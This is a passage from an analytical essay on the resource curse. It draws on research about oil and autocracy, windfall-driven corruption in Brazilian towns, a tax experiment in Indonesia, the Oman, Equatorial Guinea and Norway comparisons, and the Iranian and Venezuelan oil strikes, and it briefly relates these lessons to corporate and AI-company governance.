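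It is harder to separate the effect of oil from the effect of being in the Middle East and North Africa among the richest producers. Andersen and Ross list eleven countries that produced at least $500 of oil per head in 1970. Eight are in that region, and the others are Gabon, Trinidad and Venezuela. Trinidad and Venezuela were already democracies, so Gabon is the only autocracy on the list from outside the region. Countries such as Angola and Russia have since provided more evidence from elsewhere, but at very high levels of oil income it is nearly impossible to say how much autocracy is due to oil and how much to the region.

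The remaining disagreement is narrower than the article titles suggest. Few researchers dispute that oil-rich autocracies rarely became democracies after about 1980, or that this pattern is unclear in earlier years. Researchers still disagree about whether oil was the cause and how far the finding extends beyond the Middle East.

### Keeping autocrats and creating them

An average democracy score combines two possible effects of oil. Oil might help an autocrat stay in power, or it might help an elected leader become an autocrat. The evidence for the first effect is much better.

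Some of the evidence comes from studies of individual rulers. Ross cites two that found that oil lengthens an autocrat's time in office. A third found the same for leaders in Africa, but other minerals did not lengthen their time in office. Wright and colleagues found that more oil also helps autocratic regimes fend off rival autocrats, so its benefit to rulers is not limited to resisting democracy.

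Andersen and Aslaksen found that kimberlite diamonds, which companies extract from deep rock, help autocratic leaders stay in power, as oil does, while alluvial diamonds, which people can dig out of riverbeds by hand, can shorten a leader's tenure. The obvious explanation is that a government can control a large mine much more easily than thousands of diggers. This would fit Andersen and Ross's argument about nationalization, because in both cases a resource helps the ruler only if he can capture the rent. But Ross notes that nobody had carefully tested the explanations for why resources differ.

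The studies conflict on whether oil makes democracies more stable. Some found that it does, some found no effect, and a smaller group found that it stabilizes rich democracies with strong institutions but weakens poor ones without them. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, mention several scholars who think that oil stabilizes whatever regime is in place, which in much of the developing world is an authoritarian one.

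Kevin Morrison's work suggests how the same money could stabilise both autocracies and democracies. He found that nontax revenue of all kinds went with more stable regimes, but that autocracies used it for social spending and democracies used it to tax the rich less. Thad Dunning makes a related argument about Latin America, where he thinks oil helped democracy. In very unequal countries, he argues, the rich fear that voters will take their property, and they fear it less when the government can pay for its programmes with oil.

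These results don't show that democracies are safe. Poor democracies with weak institutions may well be at risk. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* reports that the effect of oil depended less on a country's previous type of regime than on its wider economic and political institutions, which is a reason not to distinguish too sharply between autocracies and democracies. Successful takeovers by elected leaders are also rare, so a real effect could be hard to detect.

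Timing also seems to matter. Benjamin Smith argues that an oil boom makes an authoritarian regime more stable if it comes after the ruler has built a strong party or coalition, but is unlikely to do so if it comes before. His argument about rulers parallels the experience of merchants in Kuwait and Qatar, whose strength when the oil money came affected the terms they got.

The most relevant finding for company leaders is that oil income has protected people who already held unchecked power much more reliably than it has freed accountable leaders from checks on their power.

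## Brazil and Indonesia: windfalls, corruption and public scrutiny

An oil state usually has both a ruler with plenty of money and a population that pays little tax, so it is hard to tell from comparisons between countries which of the two matters. Research within Brazil and Indonesia can separate them. In Brazil, some mayors received more money than others for reasons unrelated to how they governed, while residents paid little local tax either way. In Indonesia, a political scientist changed whether people thought of government revenue as a windfall or as tax.

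The political scientist Laura Paler, in *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (2012), distinguishes two reasons why citizens fail to stop politicians from stealing. They may lack the motivation to try, perhaps because the money did not come from them, or they may not know enough about what politicians are doing. The taxation effect concerns motivation, while the evidence from Brazil is mostly about knowledge.

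### Brazilian towns just above and below a threshold

Brazil's federal government shares part of its tax revenue with municipalities. In towns with fewer than 50,000 people, one federal fund supplied about 40 per cent of the budget and local taxes only 6 per cent. Mayors had to spend 15 per cent of the money from the fund on education and 15 per cent on health, and could use the rest as they liked.

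The transfer depends on population and rises in steps. A town of 10,188 people has a coefficient of 0.6 and a town of 10,189 has one of 0.8, so if they are in the same state, one extra inhabitant brings a third more money. *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2012) compared towns just above and just below seven of these thresholds over two mayoral terms, from 2001 to 2008. These towns should be alike except for the transfer, so if their mayors behave differently, the money is the likely reason.

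Some towns received more or less than the rule prescribed, partly because special laws protected towns that lost residents when they split. Nobody audited the allocation, so officials may also have bent the rule for favoured towns. Brollo and colleagues therefore used only the differences in transfers that the rule produced. They found no sign that towns manipulated the statistics office's population estimates to get just above a threshold, and the towns on either side had similar living conditions in 1980, before the current thresholds existed.

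The corruption data came from a federal programme that began in 2003 and chose municipalities to audit by public lottery. The broad measure counted any irregularity, including some that might only be bad administration, such as expenses without proof of payment. The narrow measure counted only serious cases such as fraud, over-invoicing and rigged bids. The table gives the estimated effects of a 10 per cent rise in transfers.

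| Outcome | Average | Effect of 10% more transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors with any irregularity | 79% | +4.7 points |
| Mayors with a serious violation | 46% | +7.3 points |
| Share of audited money tied to serious violations | 2.1% | +0.9 points |
| Incumbents re-elected, among those who ran | 59% | +4 points |
| Opponents with a college degree | 44% | −2.7 points |

The direction of the corruption result is more certain than its size. The published standard errors give a 95 per cent interval of about 2 to 12.5 points for serious violations. Most of the seven thresholds give no clear result alone, and the share of money tied to irregularities of any kind did not rise significantly. Jiang (2024), in *The Political Resource Curse Redux*, reanalysed a smaller sample and again found more serious corruption, but mostly insignificant effects on re-election and on opponents' education. Real effects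 are harder to detect in a smaller sample, so these findings cast only mild doubt on the last two rows.

Most of the audits covered projects that other federal grants had paid for, so the results are harder to explain by mayors simply having more of this fund to steal from. The extra money seems to have made them more careless or dishonest in general.

### Why more money weakens the voters

Brollo and colleagues explain the result with a model in which voters judge a mayor's competence by the services he provides and cannot see what he steals. Suppose voters expect a mayor to steal 1 million reais from a budget of 10 million, and an average mayor would turn the other 9 million into services worth 9 million. If he steals 2 million, services fall to 8 million and he looks 11 per cent less competent than average. If his budget is 20 million and voters still expect him to steal 1 million, stealing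 2 million lowers services from 19 million to 18 million, and he looks only 5 per cent less competent. With the larger budget, he loses fewer votes for stealing the same amount.

The model also predicts that a bigger budget attracts less able challengers more than able ones, because people with poor prospects outside politics have less to lose if auditors catch them. Weaker opponents then make it easier for the mayor to win re-election even though he steals more. Education is a rough measure of ability, but auditors found serious violations by 49 per cent of mayors without a degree and 41 per cent of those with one.

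Voters in this model know how large the budget is and care about services as much as they would anywhere else. Paying no tax has not made them lose interest. In the real towns, local taxes on both sides of a threshold were too small for the taxation effect to explain the difference.

A lottery decided the timing of the audits, so some voters learned of corruption before an election and others only afterwards. Brollo and colleagues used this to test whether larger transfers protect corrupt mayors. About 41 per cent of mayors eligible for another term won one. A rise of 1.84 points (one standard deviation) in the share of audited money tied to serious violations lowered the chance of re-election by 20 points if the report came out before the vote. An extra 1.3 million reais in transfers reduced that drop by 3.4 points, or about a sixth. Most of the effect came from mayors who did not run again,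 presumably because they or their parties expected to lose.

So larger transfers weakened the voters' threat but left most of it intact. Since 1.3 million reais is about 40 per cent of the average transfer, a 10 per cent increase would weaken the penalty by only about 4 per cent. The same increase made serious violations 16 per cent more common. Both estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that weaker punishment does not fully explain the rise in violations. Perhaps mayors with more money also have more chances to steal.

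These transfers also brought residents some benefits. Brollo and colleagues cite work by Stephan Litschig, who found that larger transfers from the same fund in the 1980s raised spending on schools and improved literacy. They also warn that their own result may not hold in places with a long tradition of good government, since auditors found some irregularity in most of the towns.

### Oil royalties and the elections after 1997

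Oil gave some Brazilian towns a much larger windfall. A 1997 law raised royalties from 5 to 10 per cent of the value of output and tied them to the international oil price. Payments to municipalities rose from 167 million reais in 1997 to 4.7 billion in 2008, about 27-fold in real terms. A town's share of offshore royalties depended mainly on whether it faced an oilfield, according to lines that the national statistics bureau drew from the coast. Mayors had no control over their town's location or how much oil the companies pumped.

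Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?*, found that oil-rich Brazilian municipalities received more revenue and reported spending correspondingly more on public goods and services. But surveys and administrative records showed that infrastructure, social transfers and household income rose much less than the reported spending implied, if at all. In the working-paper version, Caselli and Michaels (2009) also found, using media and federal police records, that very large oil output led to more allegations of illegal activity involving mayors. Some of that increase may reflect closer attention from journalists and police to towns that had suddenly become rich.

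Monteiro and Ferraz (2011), in *Does Oil Make Leaders Unaccountable?*, found that towns with more oil royalties hired many more public employees, with no significant improvement in education or health services. The hiring is evidence against one explanation for the poor services other than theft, which is that mayors were cautious about spending because oil income rises and falls. A cautious mayor would have avoided hiring staff the town could not afford after a price drop.

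The hiring seems to have helped mayors in 2000, the first election after the boom began. A one-standard-deviation rise in royalties increased an incumbent's chance of re-election by 16 percentage points, or 32 per cent. The advantage had disappeared by 2004 and did not return in 2008, although royalties kept growing and towns hired heavily again before the 2004 election.

Monteiro and Ferraz think that few voters in 2000 knew how much oil money their town was getting, so they took the new jobs as a sign of a capable mayor. Later, they argue, voters knew about the money and could see that services had not improved. Mayors in towns with local media had more trouble winning in 2008, which fits this explanation. The hiring before the 2004 election brought mayors no similar electoral reward, which is evidence against a simple version of the spending effect in which the jobs themselves buy votes.

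This account is more hopeful than the one Brollo and colleagues give. If mayors benefit because voters don't know the size of the budget, publicity should end the benefit. If they benefit because a big budget makes theft harder to notice and attracts weak challengers, the benefit can last even when everyone knows the budget. Monteiro and Ferraz, unlike Brollo and colleagues, found little change in the pool of candidates. A 27-fold rise in oil money would also attract attention, while few residents would notice that an obscure federal formula gave their town a third more than a neighboring town. That may be why the advantage from federal transfers still showed up in 2004 and 2008, more than two decades after the government set the thresholds.

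Voting out a corrupt mayor doesn't necessarily end the corruption, however. *The Effects of Oil Windfalls on Political Corruption* (2020), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, also uses the geographic rule for offshore royalties. It reports 29 per cent more corruption for each one-standard-deviation rise in royalties. The effect was larger after elections held during booms, which fits the preprint's model, in which windfalls attract corrupt candidates. If the model is right, voters may keep replacing one corrupt mayor with another for as long as the windfall lasts.

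### Paler's experiment in Blora

None of the Brazilian research varied whether residents paid for their government. *Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) did so during a public awareness campaign with 1,863 citizens in Blora, a district of Central Java. One experiment presented government revenue to some participants as a windfall and to others as tax. A second experiment in the same campaign varied whether participants received information about how the government spent its money.

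Paler then used a survey and a postcard campaign to measure how willing people were to monitor the government, whether they took political action and whether they supported the incumbent. The postcards are useful because sending one takes more effort than telling an interviewer that one cares about corruption.

The tax group was more willing to monitor the government and took more political action against the incumbent. This is direct evidence for the taxation effect because participants were assigned to the groups at random, so religion, colonial history or other background differences should not explain the result. But once people had information about spending, the windfall group cared just as much about misused revenue as the tax group did.

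That second finding limits what the taxation effect can explain. People who thought of the money as a windfall were less inclined to monitor the government, but they still objected when they learned how it had misused the money. The Brazilian audits are consistent with this. Local taxes paid for very little in those towns, yet mayors whose corruption became public before an election were much less likely to stay in office.

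The calculations behind Paler's article have mostly held up. FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that Loomas and colleagues reran her code on her data in 2022 and reproduced seven of the eight claims they tested, four of them only approximately. The rerun used the same data, so it doesn't show whether people in another district would react the same way.

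An experiment like this can only measure how people respond to a campaign. Rentier-state theory is mainly about people who have paid little tax for most of their lives, and who may have lost, or never formed, the habit of asking what their government does. A lifetime of paying little tax could affect people much more than a campaign does, or the effect of taxation could fade as people get used to paying. Ross found that the political response to a tax rise came at once or not at all, which is some reason to suspect that the effect fades. Paler also measured what citizens did, so her results don't show whether any politician in Blora behaved better as a result.

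### Later experiments on tax and accountability

Later research suggests that the source of the money matters less than Paler's tax result might imply. *Accountability and taxation* tested two features of taxation in an experiment and found that people demanded more accountability when both were present. This supports the taxation effect, but it also suggests that calling a payment a tax is not enough to make people scrutinize the government much more.

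Alvarado et al. (2024) ran a survey experiment in Peruvian districts that receive mining fees. They varied whether the money came from local taxes or from the fees, and whether people were encouraged to see it as their own, but kept the size of the budget the same. This matters because a real windfall usually also makes the budget bigger, and in Brazil the bigger budget alone was enough to change how mayors behaved.

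People's sense of ownership was easier to shift for taxes than for mining fees, but many people were hardly aware of paying tax, which weakened their sense that the tax money was theirs. According to Alvarado et al., recent research suggests that the link between taxation and accountability may depend less on the source of revenue than on how citizens expect the government to use it. If so, people who pay tax without noticing may watch the government no more closely than people who pay nothing, while those who firmly believe the oil belongs to the nation may watch closely even if they pay nothing.

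All of this happened under elected governments. Brazilian mayors faced federal auditors they could not dismiss and a press they did not own, and Paler's participants could criticise the incumbent on a postcard. An oil-rich autocrat may be able to keep people from getting the information that made the difference in both countries. Ross cites research finding that oil reduces media freedom in autocracies, and notes that governments often hide how much they earn from resources and where the money goes. He also points out that comparisons within a country, though often more convincing than those between countries, can hardly test how long an autocracy lasts.

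For a company, the evidence from Brazil and Indonesia is mainly relevant to whether people who did not supply the company's money can still find out how its leaders use it.

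## Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea: oil wealth under different rulers

Brazilian mayors who wasted a windfall could lose the next election. Many oil-rich rulers don't face that risk, yet some have spent heavily on their people and others almost nothing, even with similar incomes.

### Two autocrats with similar rents

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea, a small country in Central Africa. Both received natural-resource rents of slightly more than $8,000 per head between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the early 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades, Sultan Qaboos in Oman and Teodoro Obiang in Equatorial Guinea. The table gives deaths per 1,000 live births.

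| Country | 1971 | 2010 | Fall | Regional average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 | 94% | 32 (Middle East) |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 | 59% | 89 (sub-Saharan Africa) |

Eibl and Hertog label the Omani figures child mortality (normally deaths before age five) and the other figures infant mortality (deaths before age one). An infant mortality rate of 263 would be extraordinarily high, so both rows probably count deaths before five. If the other figures do count only infant deaths, the true gap in 2010 was even wider, because child mortality includes every infant death.

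The dates matter more, because Oman had a head start of about 25 years. Obiang took power in 1979, but Equatorial Guinea's large offshore fields began producing only in the 1990s. Comparing the two countries therefore exaggerates how differently their rulers used the money. But by 2010 Obiang had received large rents for well over a decade, and children in his country were still more likely to die than children in the region as a whole, much of which was far poorer. Eibl and Hertog describe a state that barely exists outside the security services and a small presidential entourage that keeps the oil wealth.

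### What changed in Oman

Oman's government was not generous with its oil income at first. Qaboos's father, Sultan Said, was obsessed with staying out of debt and stalled most of the few health and education projects he started. His 1968 budget gave 75 per cent to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education. He told British diplomats that Britain had lost India by educating Indians.

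A rebellion began in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965. In 1968 the rebels became openly Marxist and set out to liberate the whole country and the neighbouring sheikhdoms. Their main grievance was that Oman stayed poor while its oil revenue grew and living standards rose elsewhere in the Gulf. A second movement started organising discontented young Omanis across the country in 1969. The British Consul General doubted that Said could survive beyond 1971. In July 1970, after the second movement had attacked soldiers outside Dhofar, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British backing.

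By 1971 government spending had more than doubled, from 20.6 million to 46 million rials. The number of pupils rose from 750 to 10,000 in the second half of 1970, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Qaboos also kept spending on the army, which still took 45 per cent of a much larger budget in 1975. He had defeated the rebels by 1976 but went on paying for schools and clinics.

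Most of the new schools opened before the oil price jumped at the end of 1973, and Said's oil income had grown without him spending it on his people, so the timing points to the rebellion as the cause. The rebellion persuaded Said's son and the British, but not Said himself, and they removed him. Without an impatient heir or a foreign backer who wanted stability, the same revolt might have led only to more soldiers. Eibl and Hertog accept that British advisers and the family rivalry make Oman unusual, but reply that other Arabian oil monarchies also expanded welfare quickly after unrest, including some with no colonial power or palace coup.

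### Why a threatened ruler shares

The spending effect implies that oil states provide generous welfare, but several mathematical models of these states predict that rulers neglect it. In those models, a ruler with oil gains little from schools and clinics because he does not need a productive population to tax, and educated people may organise against him. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers neglect welfare by default, and stop doing so when an organised movement with a mass following tries to take over the central government.

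A variant of the withholding condition captures the argument. Let V be what holding office is worth to the ruler, d the amount by which a concession lowers his chance of losing office, and C the cost of the concession. He concedes when

d × V > C.

Suppose office is worth 1,000 to a ruler and a national programme of schools and clinics costs 50. If nobody is organised against him, the programme might lower his risk of losing office by one percentage point, which is worth 10, so he keeps the money. If rebels are close to overthrowing him, it might lower the risk by 20 points, which is worth 200, so he pays for it. A parliament with real power might take away half the value of his office, or 500, so he refuses one even when rebels are close. The numbers are invented, but Qaboos did roughly this.

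Oil makes C easier to pay. A ruler without oil may have to cut the army's budget or tax the rich to pay for schools during a revolt, and both are dangerous. With oil, he can pay for both soldiers and schools.

The kind of threat also matters. Better clinics do little to change the minds of separatists who want their own state, so d is close to zero. A ruler can pay off a rival prince or general individually, which costs much less than a welfare state. The best-known attempt to remove Obiang, in 2004, was a plot by foreign mercenaries, which is the kind of threat that gives a ruler reason to hire guards.

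Cordella and Onder (2020) argue in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* that sharing a large part of oil wealth can prevent conflict but sharing a small part can trigger it. If they are right, a ruler unwilling to share much might be safer sharing nothing.

### Testing the argument beyond Oman

Eibl and Hertog tested their argument on countries around the world from 1950 onwards. Experts had rated the strength of each country's anti-system movements in each year, and a country counted as threatened once they judged that a movement posed a substantial threat to the regime. A country counted as oil-rich if it consistently received at least $500 in oil rents per head. For each threatened country, Eibl and Hertog used its own earlier record and that of unthreatened countries to estimate how schooling and health care would have developed without the threat. The table shows the average difference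 between actual outcomes and these estimates over the next 15 years. "Unclear" means that the difference was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Outcome | Oil-rich, movement seeking central power | Oil-poor, movement seeking central power | Oil-rich, separatist movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary school enrolment | +15.0 points | unclear | unclear |
| Primary school enrolment | +9.7 points | −5.9 points | −8.9 points |
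| Equal access to health care (0–4 scale) | +0.25 | unclear | unclear |
| Equal access to education (0–4 scale) | +0.22 | unclear | +0.36 |

Only oil-rich countries facing a movement that sought central power improved on all four measures. The secondary school result is the most persuasive, because secondary schools are expensive and many countries were already close to full primary enrolment. But it is based on nine threatened countries. The +0.36 for separatist movements is evidence against the argument, though it is based on just five countries.

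A second statistical method, which let the effect of a threat vary with the amount of oil, gave similar results except for primary enrolment. The pattern held for left-wing movements but not clearly for religious or fascist ones, perhaps because left-wing movements demand redistribution. It disappeared when Eibl and Hertog replaced oil with mineral rents or foreign aid, although those sources of income were much smaller.

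Revolts do not happen at random, and neglect may cause them. Eibl and Hertog found broadly similar trends in threatened and other countries before the threats began; different trends could have seriously distorted the comparison. Repression also rose after a threat in every group of countries, so people in threatened oil states typically got both better schools and harsher policing.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

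The two autocrats also had to pay the people who kept them in office. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, the political scientists Bueno de Mesquita and Smith start from the sizes of two groups, the supporters a leader needs to stay in office, called the winning coalition, and the larger pool he can draw them from. Under a directly elected president, the pool is all adults and the coalition is half of them, while a military junta may need only a few officers.

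Suppose a ruler has $100 million to spend. He can give it to his supporters in cash or spend it on clinics that are worth $300 to every resident. If he needs 1,000 supporters, he can pay each of them $100,000, so they prefer cash. If he needs a million, each gets only $100, so they prefer the clinics. A ruler who needs a large coalition of supporters therefore has to provide public services even if he cares only about himself.

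A small coalition is also cheaper to keep loyal. A rival can offer a supporter money today but cannot credibly promise him a place later, since the rival may prefer other people once in power. If a ruler needs 1,000 people from a pool of a million, a supporter who defects has perhaps one chance in a thousand of getting into the next coalition, so he will stay for much less than $100,000 and the ruler can keep the difference. If the ruler needed half the pool, a defector would have an even chance of inclusion and would lose little if left out, because the clinics are open to everybody.

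Oil rents reduce the revenue a ruler loses when he represses people outside his coalition. When protest grows, he can improve services, or he can close newspapers and ban meetings so that people cannot organise. Newspapers and meetings also help people trade and work, so banning them shrinks the economy. For example, if two rulers each have revenue of 100 and must pay their coalitions 85, a crackdown that cuts tax revenue by a fifth leaves a ruler who lives entirely on taxes with 80, which is too little to pay his supporters. A ruler who gets 90 from oil and 10 from taxes still has 98 and can pay them in full.

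Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this on data about when leaders lost office. For leaders with small coalitions, nontax revenue worth 10 per cent of GDP cut the risk of removal by about half, and oil exports worth 10 per cent of GDP cut it by about a fifth. Neither clearly helped leaders with large coalitions. Growing protest usually raised the risk by 20 to 30 per cent for leaders with small coalitions, but not for those with large ones.

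The weak point is the measure of the coalition. It gives each country a point for each of four features: a non-military government, a chief executive who did not inherit office or win it in a rigged vote, open recruitment to that office, and competing parties. This is closer to a measure of democracy than a count of supporters, so the results mainly confirm that rents help autocrats more than elected leaders.

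The model also fits Equatorial Guinea better than Oman. Both rulers needed few supporters and had reason to suppress opposition, so coalition size does not explain why only one of them built clinics. Eibl and Hertog's argument about the threat of revolt helps explain the difference. Schools and clinics make people better off without helping them much to organise, at least at first, so Qaboos could provide them while keeping political power to himself.

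### Norway before and after oil

Norwegians could remove their government without a rebellion long before they had oil. Norway has had a constitution and a parliament, the Storting, since 1814. Cabinets have depended on parliament's support since 1884. All men could vote from 1898 and all women from 1913. The country also had independent courts, a professional civil service and a competitive press when companies discovered the large Ekofisk field in 1969. The German occupation of 1940–45 interrupted these institutions, but Norwegians restored them afterwards.

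The state collects the rent in two main ways. Oil companies pay ordinary company tax plus a special petroleum tax, which together take 78 per cent of profit. If the barrel that costs $10 to extract sells for $70, and the company can deduct the whole cost, the state takes $46.80 of the $60 profit and the company keeps $13.20. At a price of $30, the state takes $15.60 and the company keeps $4.40, so the company still has a reason to pump.

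The state also owns part of the oil industry. It founded the oil company Statoil, now Equinor, in 1972 and still holds about two-thirds of the shares. Since 1985 it has also held direct stakes in oilfields, paying its part of the costs and receiving its part of the income. Norway set up these arrangements while other governments were nationalizing their oil industries.

Norway puts the state's net oil income into a fund that invests only abroad. Parliament created the fund in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. The finance ministry sets the investment strategy and the central bank manages the money, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures*. Under a spending rule from 2001, the government may on average spend only the fund's expected real return. It first estimated that return at 4 per cent a year, and lowered the estimate to 3 per cent in 2017. The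 actual real return after costs averaged 4.3 per cent a year between 1998 and 2025. If that continued and the government withdrew 3 per cent each year, the fund would grow by roughly 1.3 per cent a year in real terms even without new oil money.

The fund held 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about $2.35 trillion at the exchange rate used in Habertürk's *Norveç Varlık Fonu 30 milyar dolar kaybetti* (2026), or around $420,000 for each resident. Three months earlier the fund held 22,683 billion kroner, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments*. Most of the fall came from a stronger krone.

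The 2027 budget illustrates how the rule works in practice. In October 2026 the government proposed to spend 608.4 billion kroner from the fund, or 2.7 per cent of its value, as Solsvik and Wagner (2026) reported in *Norwegische Regierung will mehr Geld aus Staatsfonds entnehmen*. The governing Labour Party had no majority and had to negotiate with four other parties, which had their own spending plans. The fund held more than two trillion dollars, but the parties' November deal raised the withdrawal by only 7.4 billion kroner, or about 1 per cent, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026).

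A parliamentary majority could abandon Norway's spending rule at any time. The rule probably survives because a party that wanted to break it would have to do so in front of voters and rivals who can see the fund's accounts. A savings fund alone would not have this effect. Kuwait has had one since 1953, and its emirs have still closed parliament three times.

Unlike the king in the invented example, Norway also kept taxing its residents, who still pay for most public spending. This fits the taxation effect, but voters who already controlled the government may have chosen to keep the taxes and save the oil money, in which case the taxes are a result of accountable government rather than its cause.

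### Did democracy protect Norway?

Several studies suggest that oil does little political harm where leaders already answer to voters. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that nontax revenue, oil and aid had no clear effect on later political institutions where leaders depended on a large coalition, but shrank the coalition further where it was already small. They also cite Egorov and colleagues, who found that higher oil revenues, reserves and prices reduced press freedom in autocracies but had little effect in democracies. Andersen and Ross likewise found no effect of oil on existing democracies.

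Norway adds less to this evidence than its fame suggests, because it differed from most oil states in many ways besides democracy. It was already fairly rich, its population was small and well educated, and it belonged to NATO. Its oil lay far out at sea, where no local armed group could seize it, and was found late enough for officials to learn from other producers' mistakes. Any of these differences could explain the outcome, and it is impossible to tell from a single country which did. Ross's 2001 estimates also imply that oil should do little harm to democracy in a rich country.

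Studies that cover many countries have a similar problem, because most established democracies were also rich. Poor democracies with oil would be a better test, but there are few. Of the two oil-rich democracies outside the Middle East in 1970, Trinidad is still a democracy and Venezuela is not. So having elections before the oil arrives may help a democracy survive, but does not guarantee it.

The three countries suggest two conditions under which people benefit from a ruler's rents. The first is that, when the money arrives, the government already has to follow rules that courts, voters or rival parties can enforce. Such rules are much easier to agree on early, when nobody knows how much they will be giving up. The second is that the people can credibly threaten to remove the ruler. Norwegians had both and kept control of the money. Omanis had only the threat, which won them schools and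 clinics that outlasted the rebellion, but little say in government. Equatorial Guinea seems to have had neither. For AI companies, the cases are relevant to whether charters and boards set up before the large profits arrive will still constrain the company afterwards, and to who could remove a leader who ignored them.

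## Iran in 1978 and Venezuela in 2002: oil workers on strike

A ruler with oil can do without most taxpayers, but he still needs people to pump, refine and ship it. Iran, the country for which Mahdavy defined the rentier state, had few such workers. In Weekly Worker's *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*, the historian Peyman Jafari says the oil industry employed 2.3 per cent of Iran's 3.54 million workers, or 4.5 per cent including subcontractors' staff. Oil brought in $23 billion a year, according to UPI's *Iran strikers seize building* (1978). That is about $145,000 per oil worker, even counting subcontractors' staff. Because so few people produced the rent, a strike by a small group could stop nearly all of it.

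### How the Iranian strike grew

*Oil, labour and revolution in Iran* (Jafari, 2018) gives the fullest account of the strike, using secret police files, newspapers and interviews with 20 oil workers. The dispute began in July 1978, when a secret committee at the Tehran refinery demanded an allowance to cover rents, which the workers said had quadrupled that year. Mass demonstrations against the Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, had been going on since January. On 8 September, workers and their families put up tents outside the refinery, and on the same day soldiers killed 79 demonstrators elsewhere in Tehran. Tanks arrived to clear the tents the next night, and 500 of the refinery's 1,500 employees went on strike. The strikers were all blue-collar workers, and production continued because the white-collar staff stayed in the control rooms.

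The strike spread in October to Abadan, the site of the world's largest refinery, and then to the southern oilfields and the export terminal on Kharg Island. The government helped to spread the strike on 14 October, when soldiers and secret police entered the Abadan refinery, broke up a gathering of about 80 employees and arrested eight of them. Management then accepted 18 of the strikers' 74 demands, but the strikers refused to return to work until the authorities made amends for the arrests.

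By the end of the month the strikers wanted an end to martial law, the release of political prisoners and the abolition of the secret police. Houshang Ansari, head of the National Iranian Oil Company, said he could consider only their economic demands. The withholding condition would lead us to expect this, because a pay rise for tens of thousands of people cost the Shah little, while the political demands could have ended his rule.

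About 37,000 workers in the south were on strike by early November. Jafari writes that production fell from more than six million barrels a day to little more than one million. The research institute Resources for the Future gives similar figures, 5.8 million and 1.1 million. Time's *A grim week of strikes, slowdowns and lingering discontent* gives a low of about 1.5 million.

Exports fell further than production because the strikers kept pumping about 350,000 barrels a day for use at home, to avoid losing public support as winter approached. Some members of the Western consortium that produced most of Iran's oil estimated that only 400,000 barrels a day remained for export. Time estimated that the government was losing about $60 million a day. At that rate, a year's losses would equal almost all of an annual income of $23 billion.

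A few people could sometimes stop the oil. One supervisor failed to persuade the workers at three production units to join the strike, so he and a few colleagues closed a valve on the pipeline that all three units used.

### Pay rises, soldiers and substitutes

The government first offered a 12.5 per cent pay rise. On 31 October it sent troops to occupy the main oilfields and refineries, and it evicted some strikers from company housing. A military government took over in early November, arrested about 200 strike leaders and threatened to dismiss or arrest anyone who refused to work. The threat mattered because strikers had run fairly little risk of dismissal until then. Iranian law let an employer lay off a worker only after six days of unexcused absence, so some strikers came in on the fifth day and then left.

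The army also brought in retired workers and navy technicians. Some of the navy men did not know which way the oil was supposed to flow through the pipelines, and they did an estimated $3 million of damage in the Aghajari field. Soldiers were more useful for forcing the regular staff back to work, sometimes at bayonet point, but many of those who returned to the Abadan refinery worked as slowly as they could.

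The pay offer rose to 22 per cent. By 19 November about 80 per cent of the southern workers had returned, and by 24 November production was almost back to normal. Jafari thinks the concessions, the force, the substitutes and the strikers' lack of a national organisation all contributed to the return. UPI reported at the time that many workers went back to collect the rise and keep their jobs.

The recovery ended in December, when a new slowdown immediately cut output by two million barrels a day, a third of the normal level (The Harvard Crimson, 1978). The government had ended one strike with money and soldiers, but it had not shown that it could produce oil without the strikers.

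### How much the strike contributed to the Shah's fall

*Fluid History* (Jafari, 2018) argues that the Shah had survived months of mass demonstrations before the oil strikes paralysed and split the state, and that the strikes also helped decide who replaced him. In January 1979 an Oil Strikes Coordinating Committee took over production. Two weeks after it started work, the exiled cleric Ruhollah Khomeini ordered the creation of a Council of the Islamic Revolution. Jafari thinks the council could act as a rival government only because the committee had already taken over oil production, one of the state's main functions. The Shah left Iran that month, and an uprising in February ended the monarchy. Jafari concludes that Khomeini was able to determine the outcome of the revolution by taking control of the strikes.

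The timing supports him, but the Shah faced many other problems at the same time. Teachers, bank employees, journalists and court staff were also on strike. Washington was sending the Shah mixed messages, and his own officials were leaving, including Ansari, who flew to Paris in November and resigned. Historians still disagree about how much the oil workers mattered apart from the economic damage they did.

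Workers at the Tehran refinery had also struck in 1974, and the authorities arrested 50 of them and dissolved their union. The workers had much the same jobs and skills in 1978, but by then there was a revolution for them to join, and the Shah was veering between concessions and force. The 1978 strike probably did a great deal to bring him down, but it is unlikely that it could have done so without the revolution.

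Iran's oil workers did not keep the power they had in January 1979. They gave the new government's oil minister a near-riotous reception on his first visit to Abadan, according to MERIP (1980), and by early 1980 production was no more than two million barrels a day. They also set up workers' councils, which the new state eventually repressed.

### The stoppage in Venezuela

Venezuela's state oil company, Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA), supplied about half of the government's revenue and 80 per cent of the country's export earnings. Many outsiders considered it one of the best-run state oil companies in the world. Hugo Chávez, who won the presidency in 1998, moved authority over the industry from the company to a ministry. His opponents called a general strike on 2 December 2002 to demand a non-binding referendum on his rule, and four executives he had fired coordinated the shutdown of the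 oil industry, as the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported.

The strike lasted 63 days and involved nearly half of PDVSA's workers, according to *Energy Security* (2006), a report by the GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress. Most of the strikers seem to have been technicians and office staff. The Revolutionary Communist Group, which supported Chávez, says that most production workers stayed at their posts. That may well be true, but they could not have kept the oil flowing for long, because when refineries close and tankers stop, the storage tanks fill up and the wells have to stop too.

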